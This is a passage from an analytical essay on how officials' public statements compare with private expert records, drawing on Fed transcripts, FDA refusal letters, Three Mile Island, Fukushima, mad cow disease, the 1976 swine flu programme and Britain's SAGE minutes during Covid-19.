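They also tried to measure how much members agreed with each other, using a program trained on speeches by members of Congress who had supported or opposed a bill. It classified about 65 per cent of unfamiliar speeches correctly. That accuracy is too low to reveal hidden disagreement at any one meeting, although greater measured agreement tended to come before rate increases.

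*Does the Fed say it all?* (Chernulich, Li and McGinn, 2024) reports a similar test on 96,872 speeches from meetings between 1982 and 2016. The researchers picked out 2,438 pairs of words that members had used much more often before rate increases than before cuts, or the reverse. They then used two models to forecast each rate change from the previous 100 meetings, adding word pairs from the transcripts, from the public minutes and statements, or from both. The simple model uses past rates, inflation and economic growth, while the fuller one adds surveys, professional forecasts and a large set of monthly statistics. The table gives the typical forecasting error in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

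| Information used | Simple model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Economic data only | 31.2 | 28.5 |
| Data and public texts | 30.8 | 29.2 |
| Data and transcripts | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| Data and both kinds of text | 29.0 | 28.1 |

Chernulich and colleagues conclude that the Fed "under-informs" the market, though they don't claim to know whether this is deliberate. They put the gain from the transcripts at around 5 basis points, a fair amount when rates usually move by 25. But their table shows a gain of only 2.5 in the simple model and 0.4 in the fuller one. A well-equipped analyst would have learned very little from the transcripts beyond what the economic data already showed.

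Both tests also favour the longer text. A transcript contains far more words than the minutes, so chance affects its score less, and it could predict better even if the minutes were a perfectly fair summary. In Apel and colleagues' data, the minutes' scores did vary more from meeting to meeting than the transcripts' scores did, which fits this explanation. Apel and colleagues conclude that brief minutes may be enough for accountability, but that fuller ones would help outsiders to predict policy.

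The method needs many similar decisions, so it could work for a food safety panel that meets every month but not for the single meeting at L'Aquila.

### Matching statements one by one

For a single meeting, someone has to compare the claims in the private and public texts. Suppose the dam committee's minutes contain six statements, and the official then says on the radio: "Our engineers met today, and there is no danger of the dam failing. The gauges are working. As a precaution, we will lower the water slightly."

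| Statement in the minutes | What the broadcast did with it |
|---|---|
| Failure in the coming month is unlikely | Changed it to "no danger" |
| One member puts the chance at 20 per cent | Left it out |
| The spillway has a crack | Left it out |
| Nobody has inspected the drains this year | Left it out |
| The gauges are working | Repeated it |
| The operator should lower the water by two metres | Changed it to "slightly" |

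A lenient coder, who counts a match whenever both texts cover the same subject, finds three matches in six, or 50 per cent. A strict coder, who requires the same claim at the same strength, finds one, or 17 per cent. The score also depends on how the coder divides the minutes into statements. If the crack's length and its position count as two statements, the lenient score falls to three in seven, or 43 per cent. Researchers therefore need to set their coding rules in advance and have two people code the texts independently.

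The lenient score has a worse fault, because it counts "no danger", the most misleading phrase in the broadcast, as a match and so makes the official look more open. A measure of false reassurance should count distortions separately from omissions.

### What drug companies left out

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the problems. Until 2025 the agency generally kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Patients and investors had to rely on the company's own announcement, much as L'Aquila's residents had to rely on De Bernardinis.

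FDA staff could read both the agency's letters and the companies' press releases. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) examined all 61 such letters that the agency's drug centre first issued for new drugs between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into statements, so a letter calling a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured would count as three, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. To match a statement, a press release only had to cover the same issue, even if it gave less detail, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2015).

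The companies still disclosed very little. Their press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14 per cent. They matched 22 of the 150 statements about safety problems and 30 of the 191 that raised doubts about whether the drug worked. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one company mentioned this. Lurie told The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the releases made clear that the company could not start selling the drug.

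For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release. Every statement in those letters counts as undisclosed, so the 14 per cent reflects both silence and selective reporting. These are different failings, because a company that says nothing has not reassured anyone.

Press releases are also much shorter than the letters. The average letter listed about 11 problems, and the average release covered fewer than two of them. But a company with room for only two would presumably choose the most important, and a higher death rate is surely one of those. Companies more often disclosed demands for a new clinical trial, omitting them only about 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because a new trial means a long delay and investors would want to know.

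The researchers were not neutral. Lurie was an associate commissioner at the agency, and in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, the lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015) treated the study as part of an FDA campaign to release the letters. Outsiders could not repeat the count because most of the letters were secret. But the gap was so wide that biased coding probably explains little of it.

A later study by FDA staff found even less disclosure at an earlier stage, when the agency can refuse to review an incomplete application. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these refusals. Two coders worked separately and agreed 91 per cent of the time. Companies acknowledged only 16 of the refusals and disclosed 35 of the agency's 644 reasons, or 5 per cent.

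Companies whose shares traded in the United States acknowledged 14 of their 42 refusals, while private companies acknowledged one of 35, and the company that did so was preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them, so the difference fits Bovens's view that accountability depends on a forum that can impose consequences. The difference might also exist because private companies have fewer people they need to tell.

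### Publishing the refusal letters

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and cited the 2015 study as a reason. In its announcement, the agency said companies "often misrepresent" why it has turned down their applications. That claim goes further than the study, which counted omissions, not false statements.

All the letters in the first batch concerned drugs that the agency had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that the vast majority of these letters were already public. Measuring the gap from this batch alone would have missed the drugs that never reached the market, whose makers may have had the most to hide.

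A more important release came on 4 September 2025, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. It promised to publish future letters promptly, with company names but without trade secrets. Wicks and Butler noted in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that letters about unapproved products had never been public before.

The agency kept its promise for about seven months. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned it to stop publishing the letters. According to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), the company argued that the policy was unlawful and asked that companies at least get notice and ten days to object. The agency suspended publication that month, then posted 14 more letters on 10 July, Fierce Biotech reported. It has also sought a formal rule and a change in the law to give the practice a firmer legal basis. In November, *FDA appears to pause controversial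 speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent second pause.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2015 count for announcements made since the FDA began publishing the letters, so it is unclear whether companies now disclose more. The law firm Debevoise expects them to face pressure to do so. In *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), it warned companies that investors and regulators may compare their statements with the letters and cite any discrepancies in court.

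An industry lawyer described a less welcome response at a panel that RAPS covered. She was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" from companies' once open discussions with the agency, and more worry about what the meeting minutes would contain. Her clients have an interest in stopping publication, but the Zurich experiment produced the same loss of frankness. Less frankness would also affect what the agency knows about a drug, which matters more to patients than a press release does.

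Researchers could use the interruptions to test whether publication makes companies disclose more problems. They could compare announcements made before September 2025, during the months when companies expected prompt publication, and during the pauses. If, for example, companies disclosed 14 per cent of the problems before the policy, 35 per cent while it was running and 20 per cent during a pause, publication would be the most likely cause of the changes, since few other influences would come and go on the same dates. The drop during a pause might be smaller than the true effect, because companies could still expect the agency to publish their letters once the pause ended.

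Researchers would also have to check whether the letters had changed. If FDA reviewers listed six problems instead of 11 because they knew the public would read the letters, and companies still mentioned an average of 1.5, the share disclosed would rise from 14 to 25 per cent even though the companies told the public no more than before.

### Plain language and unspoken doubts

An official who explains technical minutes to the public should change nearly every word. "We expect the dam to hold, but one of our engineers is worried" might be a fair report of the meeting, even though it would share few words with the minutes and leave out most of their statements. None of the methods is enough by itself to determine whether an official was simplifying or concealing.

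One useful check is to see which statements from the private record officials leave out in public. An official who only wants to be brief should drop comforting points about as readily as worrying ones of similar importance. If the minutes contain ten of each and the broadcast keeps five comforting points and one worrying one, brevity is a poor explanation for the difference. This check would not work on the refusal letters, because they consist almost entirely of bad news.

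A short, neutral summary would be a better standard of comparison there. The European Medicines Agency already comes close to providing one. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that after a refusal or withdrawal, the agency usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers for the public. If the regulator's one-page summary mentions the deaths and the company's one-page announcement doesn't, lack of space cannot explain the omission.

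Doubts that never enter the private record are harder to detect. If the engineer who estimated 20 per cent keeps quiet at the meeting, the minutes and the broadcast may match perfectly, and no method will find a gap. Because of the conformity effect, publication could even make the two texts more alike while the public learns less. The refusal letters have a similar limit, because they give the agency's final position but not the arguments among its reviewers. To detect the missing doubt in the dam case, researchers would have to compare the broadcast with the engineers' individual estimates as well as the minutes.

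## Nuclear accidents, mad cow disease and swine flu

Unlike a drug company, which can take days over a press release, officials in an emergency often have to speak before their experts have worked out what is happening, and the best record of what was said in private may be whatever happened to be taped. This section compares two nuclear accidents, mad cow disease and a swine flu scare by what record existed, when outsiders could read it, and what happened afterwards to the people who had spoken to the public.

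### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted, although nobody knew this until years later. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had five commissioners in Washington. The Sunshine Act let them close their meetings but required them to keep a record. According to the commission's *Transcripts of verbatim records of meetings of the NRC* (1979), they treated the emergency as one "continuous" meeting from the morning of 30 March, so any conversation with a quorum in the room was part of it.

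The day before, one of the commission's inspectors had told a press conference that the danger was over for people off site. J. Samuel Walker's history, *Three Mile Island*, uses the inspector's words as the title of its chapter on that day.

By the next morning the commissioners were far less sure. A helicopter had measured 1,200 millirems an hour just above the plant's stack. By coincidence, staff at headquarters had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground, and they advised the state to evacuate. Joseph Hendrie, the commission's chairman, told his colleagues that he and the governor, Dick Thornburgh, were like two blind men staggering around making decisions. Roger Mattson, a senior engineer at the agency, told the commissioners they ought to be moving people. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave.

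Over the weekend, engineers at headquarters feared that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. On 31 March Hendrie told reporters in the Washington area that a wider evacuation might be necessary, while Harold Denton, the official in charge at the site, told reporters in Pennsylvania that there was no near-term danger. The engineers were wrong about the chemistry, and the reactor held too little oxygen for the hydrogen to burn. Denton was right, but anyone reading that day's transcript at the time would have had good reason to doubt him.

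On 5 April the commissioners drafted a reassurance for a letter, apparently about Rancho Seco, a Californian plant with the same make of reactor. Victor Gilinsky proposed to write that the staff was "reasonably confident" that it had identified the main factors. Richard Kennedy wanted "now reasonably confident". John Ahearne remarked that the staff weren't there and the commissioners were committing them to being reasonably confident. People laughed, and Kennedy replied that the staff had said so before. Ordinary minutes would probably have recorded only that the commission had discussed a letter. The transcript shows that the experts did not choose the words that described their own confidence, although the words were fair if Kennedy remembered correctly.

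The commission began publishing these transcripts within weeks. On 17 April its general counsel recommended, in *TMI-2 Transcripts* (Bickwit, 1979), releasing those of 5 and 9 April in full, and that of 6 April without the remarks about people who might lead an inquiry. In one delicate passage, Hendrie had asked everyone in the room to keep secret an electricity company's plan to reproduce some of the accident's cooling conditions at a working plant in South Carolina, and another commissioner had joked about how the plan would sound if announced carelessly. Bickwit favoured publishing the passage unless that would break a promise. Congress would see it anyway, and he thought trying to hide it would probably fail and would draw attention to the plan.

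President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that officials and the press had not served the public's right to information well, but it found no systematic cover-up. Officials often had poor information and passed it on badly, and reporters then garbled it. The commission also taped its deliberations. At a meeting on 29 September 1979, Kemeny said that it could release the transcript once it had reported. Prat's model of expert advice favours roughly this order.

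In December 1979 Carter replaced Hendrie as chair but left him on the commission. The inquiry had criticised the agency's whole way of working, so it is hard to say how much the transcripts contributed to his replacement. Hendrie was also not the person who had told the public that the danger was over.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later became less open about the plant. In 1984 a lawyer asked for the transcripts of closed meetings about its undamaged reactor. The commission found 14 records, three of which were only minutes. It sent two transcripts but withheld large parts of them, arguing that disclosure would interfere with possible enforcement.

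### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Prime Minister Naoto Kan led a task force of all his ministers, which approved evacuating nearby residents and banned food from the area. The task force kept no minutes, according to *No record of Japan nuclear disaster meetings*, an AFP report in Emirates 24/7. This failure led Japan to tighten its rules on emergency records in 2012.

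The Independent reported in *Fukushima task force kept no records of meetings* that Yukio Edano, by then the energy minister, admitted the records were missing and apologised. A retired nuclear engineer told the paper that somebody could have taken simple notes even in extreme confusion.

Edano had been the government's chief spokesman during the accident and had repeatedly told the public that the radiation posed no immediate danger to health. According to Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During 2011 Tsunami Disaster*, an independent investigation later quoted him as saying he had feared at the time that "Tokyo will be finished" if the crisis spread. Both statements could have been honest, since the first was about radiation that day and the second was about what might happen next. But Edano was recalling his fear afterwards, and without minutes nobody can check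 whether he shared it with the task force or what the experts told him.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four major investigations of the response, which could not settle every question. On 15 March Kan went to the headquarters of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, and demanded that its workers stay. The head of the foundation behind the independent investigation said this had saved Japan, but the government's investigators thought Kan had misunderstood a plan to withdraw only some of the workers.

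A much fuller record of the same days existed in Maryland, where the American regulator recorded the telephone lines in its operations centre. It released transcripts in response to requests under the Freedom of Information Act (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *ET Transcripts*). The release of 21 February 2012 included audio requested by a public radio programme (Marketplace, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission releases audio of Fukushima disaster*, 2012). It covered 11 to 20 March, but many passages were blacked out, including sixteen and a half pages from 12 March (The Japan Times, *Transcripts sketch out NRC's 3/11 confusion*, 2012). The regulator did not otherwise edit the text or check it for accuracy.

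On 12 March Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the NRC, told his staff it was unclear whether Fukushima was yet an accident like Three Mile Island, but that it could become one. Later that day a senior colleague said it was clear that one reactor's core was damaged. Dalton (2012) reported both remarks in *NRC Releases Transcripts Of Fukushima-Daiichi Telephone Calls*. TEPCO did not publicly confirm a meltdown until May.

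The recordings were awkward for the Americans too. On 16 March Jaczko told Congress that a pool of used fuel at the plant had lost all its water, and the United States advised its citizens within 50 miles to leave, while Japan had evacuated people within about 12 miles. KTAR's *NRC officials doubted US claim on Japan crisis* reports that officials privately questioned the claim about the pool. One of them, Casto, complained that they were relying on a short helicopter video and didn't know what they had been looking at. The pool still held water, so on this point the American public heard a more alarming account than the evidence supported.

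The advice to leave depended only partly on the pool. In the same recordings, the agency's executive director for operations said he would have advised people within 50 miles to leave if the accident had happened in the United States, although that was five times the distance in American plants' emergency plans.

Jaczko resigned in 2012, after complaints about how he treated colleagues. Edano stayed in the cabinet and later led Japan's largest opposition party.

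### Mad cow disease

In 1986 British government vets identified a new brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which the newspapers called mad cow disease. Ministers needed to know whether people could catch it from beef. In 1988 the government set up a working party of four scientists under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. None of them had active research experience of this kind of disease, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*.

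The working party's report, published in February 1989, said BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. In 1990 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, a standing committee of experts, judged that any risk from eating beef was minute. That May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the cameras.

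Ministers who called beef safe in 1990 were therefore fairly close to their advisers on the probability of harm, but they left out the warning about what would happen if the advisers were wrong. Anyone could read that warning in the published report throughout the seven years in which ministers kept reassuring the public, which supports Bovens's point that publishing a document does not oblige anyone to act on it.

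The advice also became outdated. By September 1994 new research had significantly changed the scientific view of the risk to people, according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, and at least some of those responsible for public statements knew that people might have caught the disease, but the public line stayed the same. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, has killed 178 people in Britain.

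A new government set up an inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips, which took almost three years. The inquiry found that the government had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction because it believed the risk was remote, and that the "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". A minister quoted the findings at length in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 October 2000 vol 618 cc488-501* (2000). When the truth came out, people felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported that the inquiry also found that the government "did not lie", although its approach had been to sedate the public.

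If officials believed their reassurances in 1990, a rule requiring the expert committee to publish its minutes would have had no dishonesty to deter. By 1994 the rule could have been useful. If the minutes had clearly recorded the change in the experts' view, a journalist could have seen it and asked why ministers were still using the same words. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 February 2001 vol 363 cc485-555* (2001) contains a second criticism, that the official line did not allow that another view might be valid. Publishing minutes alone would not have fixed this.

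Nobody went to prison, and voters had removed the government in 1997, before the inquiry began. Commentators disagreed about whom the inquiry blamed. The Lancet's *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* describes the inquiry as blaming departments, committees and systems of communication more than individuals, while The Independent counted 26 people the inquiry publicly criticised. Gummer later entered the House of Lords and chaired the committee that advises the government on climate change.

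### The Food Standards Agency

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, partly in response to BSE. According to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Dinner/Discussion Summary* (2004), the agency's first chair, the zoologist Sir John Krebs, told a meeting that the old approach had been to "decide, announce, defend". The new agency would admit that life has risks and that science often gives no clear answer, and its board would make decisions in public.

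There is little evidence of the effect. The National Audit Office (2003) reported that 76 per cent of people had heard of the agency in 2002, up from 58 per cent in 2000, and that 60 per cent were very or fairly confident in its role. A new body usually becomes better known in its first two years whatever it does, and a single figure for confidence doesn't show a trend. Krebs wrote in Science in Parliament that surveys showed rising trust, but he was describing his own agency, and the memory of BSE was fading.

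In 2005 the agency commissioned a review from Baroness Dean, a former trade union leader. She heard from 125 organisations and individuals, and most thought the agency had kept its promises. But *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review* (Lean, 2005) reports that many had lost confidence in the agency's judgement and independence over genetically modified and organic food. Lean's newspaper had long criticised the agency on both subjects, but his account suggests that people who can watch a board decide may still suspect it made up its mind beforehand.

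The public could also ask questions at meetings. According to Wageningen University's *United Kingdom*, whether this changed any decisions "remains unanswered". *Authority Through Deliberative Governance*, by Hajer, Laws and Versteeg, describes the agency's struggle to be open about a highly technical subject.

The board still meets in public and now streams its meetings live, but it holds briefing sessions and committee meetings in private (Government Internal Audit Agency, 2026). Board members could therefore settle a difficult question at a briefing and then appear to agree on camera. Nobody seems to have compared the agency's public statements with its experts' conclusions before and after 2000. That would be a much better test of openness than asking people whether they trust the agency.

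### The odds nobody asked for

In February 1976 an army recruit died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and tests found a swine flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The virus had spread to more than 200 recruits but apparently no further. On 10 March a committee of vaccine experts met at the Center for Disease Control, and the centre's director, David Sencer, chaired the meeting. It was open, and a *New York Times* reporter attended.

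Neustadt and Fineberg, two Harvard professors, later interviewed the participants at the request of Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, they found that most members seemed to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent virologist, thought a pandemic very likely. According to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, members did not argue about these odds at the meeting because they regarded them as personal judgement, not scientific fact.

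Members gave these figures about two years later, when everyone knew that no pandemic had come and a low estimate looked wise. Some may have been more worried in March 1976 than they remembered. Even so, members agreed completely in public while their private estimates differed tenfold.

The minutes recorded an agreement that vaccine production must go ahead and that someone should plan how to give the vaccine. One member, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of injecting it. According to the reporter, he asked seriously and got no answer. Other members barely remembered his question, and Sencer, who had already dismissed the idea with his own staff, did not encourage him to say more.

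Sencer then wrote a nine-page memorandum that reached President Ford. It described "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole country. Yet almost everyone except Kilbourne had indicated to Sencer that a pandemic was less likely than not. When the health secretary and the president later asked for a numerical probability, Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, refused to give one and were proud of refusing.

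In the swine flu case, the public warnings were more alarming than the experts' private estimates of the odds justified. More than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December 1976, after doctors linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis. No pandemic came. Califano had Sencer replaced early in 1977.

The experts had not thought they needed to know the odds of a pandemic. Reuel Stallones, a member of the committee, described its logic as a table of four possibilities: a programme or no programme, with or without a pandemic. By this logic, only a pandemic without a programme would do avoidable harm to public health. If so, any chance of a pandemic, whether 2 per cent or 20, justifies vaccinating everyone. The argument fails if vaccination can itself do harm, as it did in 1976.

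In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the experts would have had to explain themselves if they had put numbers on the risk. If one person puts it at 2 per cent and another at 20, each wants to know why the other disagrees. Without numbers, someone who expects a mild pandemic and someone who expects a severe but unlikely one can both vote for vaccination without noticing that they disagree. Some of the scientists did estimate the odds, as a favour to a colleague writing an academic paper, but they disliked doing it and the figures played no part in the decision.

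Numerical probabilities would also have helped Ford to change course. Suppose the experts had told him in March 1976 that the chance of a pandemic was 10 per cent, and that if one was coming, there was a 70 per cent chance of another outbreak by August. In 100 such years, ten would bring a pandemic, and three of those ten would have no further outbreak by August. The 90 years without a pandemic would have none either. When no outbreak had appeared by August, the chance of a pandemic would therefore have fallen to 3 in 93, or about 3 per cent. Ford's advisers told him only that a pandemic remained possible and that its probability was unknown, which gave him no reason to reconsider.

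### How to record experts' odds

*Structured elicitation* is a set of methods for asking experts for probabilities and recording them before the group agrees on a phrase. The RAND Corporation developed one of the first, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. Versions differ, but a facilitator might proceed as follows with the five engineers from the dam example.

1. The facilitator writes a question that events can settle, such as "Will the dam fail before 1 May?", instead of "Is the dam safe?"
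2. Each engineer privately writes down a lowest, a highest and a best estimate, with reasons.
3. The facilitator shows everyone all the estimates without names, and the group discusses why they differ.
4. Each engineer privately gives a second set of estimates.
5. The facilitator combines them by a rule that the group chose beforehand, and keeps the individual figures.

In the first round the best estimates are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 20 per cent. During the discussion the group learns that only one engineer has seen a crack in the spillway. The second round might then give 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15 per cent, with a median of 6 and a mean of 7.6. Both averages are now above the 5 per cent at which evacuation is worth its cost, so the decision no longer depends on which average the committee uses. If the five had still disagreed as widely as before, the record would have shown that too.

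Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, added a test of the experts. The facilitator asks them questions whose answers he already knows, and gives more weight to the experts who do well. If an expert gives 90 per cent confidence ranges for 20 quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. If only nine do, the expert is far too confident, and his estimate for the dam should count for less.

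The private first round matters because it comes before anyone has heard from the chair or the most famous person in the room. At the swine flu meeting, Sencer was the chair and Kilbourne was the most famous person.

A good procedure can't supply missing knowledge. Someone who is well calibrated on ordinary questions about dams may still be unable to judge a failure that has never happened. Each round also takes time, but five people can write down a number in a few minutes, and a hurried committee could skip the test questions.

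When experts refuse to give numerical odds, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest insisting on an answer to Alexander's question: what evidence would make us change course, and what would we do instead? A committee might answer that it will make the vaccine now but start vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a stated size. Outsiders could check whether it kept that promise without knowing what odds its members had in mind.

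### Comparing the cases

| Case | Private record | When outsiders could read it | Difference from the public account | What followed for the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Transcripts of closed meetings | Some within three weeks | "Danger over" one day, talk of evacuation the next | The chair, who had not said it, lost his post |
| Fukushima, Japan | No minutes of the ministers' task force | Never | "No immediate danger", against a remembered fear for Tokyo | An apology for the missing minutes |
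| Fukushima, United States | Recorded telephone lines | After 11 months, with cuts | A claim that the pool was dry, which staff doubted | No known penalty for the claim |
| BSE | A published report, then closed committee meetings | The report at once, many other papers by 2000 | The warning left out, and later research ignored | Public criticism, after the voters had removed the government |
| Swine flu | Minutes of an open meeting, without odds | The meeting at once, the odds about two years later | Odds of mostly 2–20 per cent became "a strong possibility" | Sencer lost his post |

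The two officials who lost their posts worked where outsiders could read much of the record quickly, but five cases are far too few to show that this access led to their removal. The cases come from three countries and four decades, and presidents and voters had other reasons for removing people.

These cases are also famous because something went wrong. Inquiries rarely investigate a reassurance that was correct, or one that an official withdrew after rereading the minutes. Suppose officials hold 1,000 emergency meetings and record 900 of them. If they mislead the public after 1 per cent of the recorded meetings and 3 per cent of the others, there will be nine failures with a record and three without. Someone who studied only the failures would find that three-quarters had a record and might conclude that recording is useless, although in this example it cuts the risk by two-thirds.

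## Pandemic advice in Britain and Germany

During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists advised governments week after week for years, leaving much longer records than those of a single meeting about an earthquake or a flu virus. Britain began publishing its main scientific committee's minutes four months into the emergency, while ministers were still acting on the committee's advice. Germany's public health institute treated its minutes as internal papers and released them only after a journalist sued. Critics in Britain mostly complained that ministers used the scientists to avoid responsibility or ignored them, while many in Germany accused officials of exaggerating the danger.

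### Four months of secrecy

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises British ministers during a crisis. It has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser invites experts to suit each emergency, and co-chairs the group with the chief medical officer in a health emergency. In 2020, Patrick Vallance was chief scientific adviser and Chris Whitty was chief medical officer. SAGE first discussed the new virus on 22 January 2020 and met 105 times about it over two years.

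In earlier emergencies, SAGE had published its minutes once the danger was over. Weinberg and Pagliari recount in *Covid-19 reveals the need to review the transparency and independence* that in 2011 a House of Commons committee had called for immediate publication. In the spring of 2020 the government kept even the participants' names secret. Vallance told MPs that this was for security and to protect the participants from undue influence. But SAGE scientists interviewed for *Science advice in a crisis* (Sasse, Haddon and Nice, 2020), a study from the Institute for Government think tank, saw no overwhelming reason for the secrecy.

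After leading scientists protested in letters to *The Times* and *The Lancet*, the government released the minutes of SAGE's first 34 meetings on 29 May 2020. *Government publishes SAGE minutes*, the Government Office for Science's announcement, explained that ministers received SAGE's advice through these minutes and from Vallance and Whitty in person. The government held back the minutes of meetings after 7 May because ministers were still considering the advice in them.

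The government promised to publish later minutes within a month of each meeting. By December it had done so for about three-quarters of them, according to Sasse and colleagues. In *COVID-19 and science advice on the 'Grand Stage'*, a Cambridge study of the first 89 meetings, Baker, Concannon and colleagues (2022) found that the average publication lag fell from 99.8 days for meetings up to mid-March 2020 to 17.1 days for those in early 2021. They say the autumn 2020 average also met the 30-day target, but their own figure is 33.2 days. A few very late sets of minutes can push the average over the target even if most meet it. For example, if three-quarters come out after 20 days and the rest after 100, the average is 40 days.

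Even 17 days is a long time in a fast epidemic. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, said that cases were known very early on to double every three to four days, according to Research Professional News' *Sage minutes reveal ‘lack of urgency, need for transparency’*. At the slower rate, cases grow about 19-fold in 17 days.

In July 2020 Vallance told a House of Lords committee that "we definitely made a mistake" by not publishing the minutes and papers quickly, Research Professional News reported. He added that speculation about their contents had been "far more exciting and fruity than the truth". Whitty agreed that the delay was an error. Vallance may have been taking some of the blame for ministers, since Sasse and colleagues call the secrecy a political decision and say SAGE members had pushed for openness earlier. The minutes of 28 April show that SAGE endorsed releasing participants'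 names, six days before the government released them.

### Minutes without disagreement

SAGE's secretariat wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, and participants checked them for technical accuracy. In its closing submission to the public inquiry into the pandemic, the Government Office for Science (2024) traces this format to the Hine Review, which examined Britain's response to swine flu in 2009. The office argues that a consensus statement summarises current knowledge, including how certain it is, without requiring anyone to suppress dissent. Many participants told the inquiry that the discussions had been robust.

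The minutes recorded little of that argument. Baker and colleagues searched all 89 sets for phrases such as "disagree" and "does not agree" and found none. Meetings averaged 15 named experts in the first two months and 38 by 2021, so it isn't believable that they agreed on everything for 16 months. Vallance and Whitty have both said that they did not. This search would miss milder wording such as "some participants were less sure", but the Institute for Government also found that the minutes rarely recorded disagreement. Weinberg and Pagliari note that after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Britain's Health Protection Agency had recommended recording disagreements within SAGE.

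The minutes of 13 March 2020 record that SAGE was "unanimous" that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. Ten days later Britain went into lockdown. According to the BBC, Vallance later told the inquiry that the scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave. Britain did have a second wave, so the unanimous forecast proved sounder than the plan that went with it. But the minutes don't show whether anyone at the meeting doubted the plan.

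Publishing minutes early can help outsiders correct the experts as well as the officials who quote them. Other scientists might have challenged the plan if they had seen the minutes in March. After the minutes were published, Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at Edinburgh, criticised SAGE's early assumption that nobody could contain the virus. She also questioned its conclusion, reached when the health agency could trace only five cases a week, that contact tracing would stop being useful once the virus was spreading within the country. Her criticisms might have changed the advice in February, but by June the first wave had largely passed.

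Baker and colleagues also measured how the minutes expressed certainty. They counted hedges (such as "may" and "possibly"), boosters (such as "clear" and "will"), and the committee's references to itself (such as "SAGE advised"). The table gives the number of each per 1,000 words.

| Meetings | Average publication lag (days) | Hedges | Boosters | Self-references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-March 2020 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
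| Mid-March to May 2020 | 41.5 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| June to September 2020 | 40.9 | 25.8 | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Late September to December 2020 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| January to May 2021 | 17.1 | 33.0 | 16.5 | 1.2 |

Hedges and boosters both became more common, which Baker and colleagues take as a sign that SAGE was learning to separate what it knew from what it didn't. They also suggest that SAGE may have been protecting its reputation by keeping its distance from policy. Hedging did not rise significantly until late September 2020, after SAGE had recommended a short lockdown and ministers had declined to impose one. If publication alone had caused the change, it should have appeared in June, when SAGE first knew that the public would soon read its minutes.

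Counting words can't show whether the scientists used the right ones, because "may" is accurate for a doubtful claim but evasive for a well-established one. Researchers would have to compare each claim with the evidence available at the time.

At its fourth meeting, on 4 February 2020, SAGE asked participants to say how confident they were in their statements where possible. The minutes of only four of the first 30 meetings included a confidence label, once each, but labels appeared more regularly from May. Of the 405 labels that Baker and colleagues counted, 53 per cent expressed high confidence, 34 per cent medium and 14 per cent low. SAGE therefore used the labels least when the evidence was poorest. The labels also don't show how far the experts differed. "Medium confidence" could describe 20 people who were all moderately sure, or ten who were certain and ten who had serious doubts.

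Some of Sasse and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether the advisers had censored themselves by giving only advice that ministers were likely to accept. Sasse and colleagues reject the charge that ministers had "captured" Vallance and Whitty, but any self-censorship would not appear in the minutes.

### Checking "following the science"

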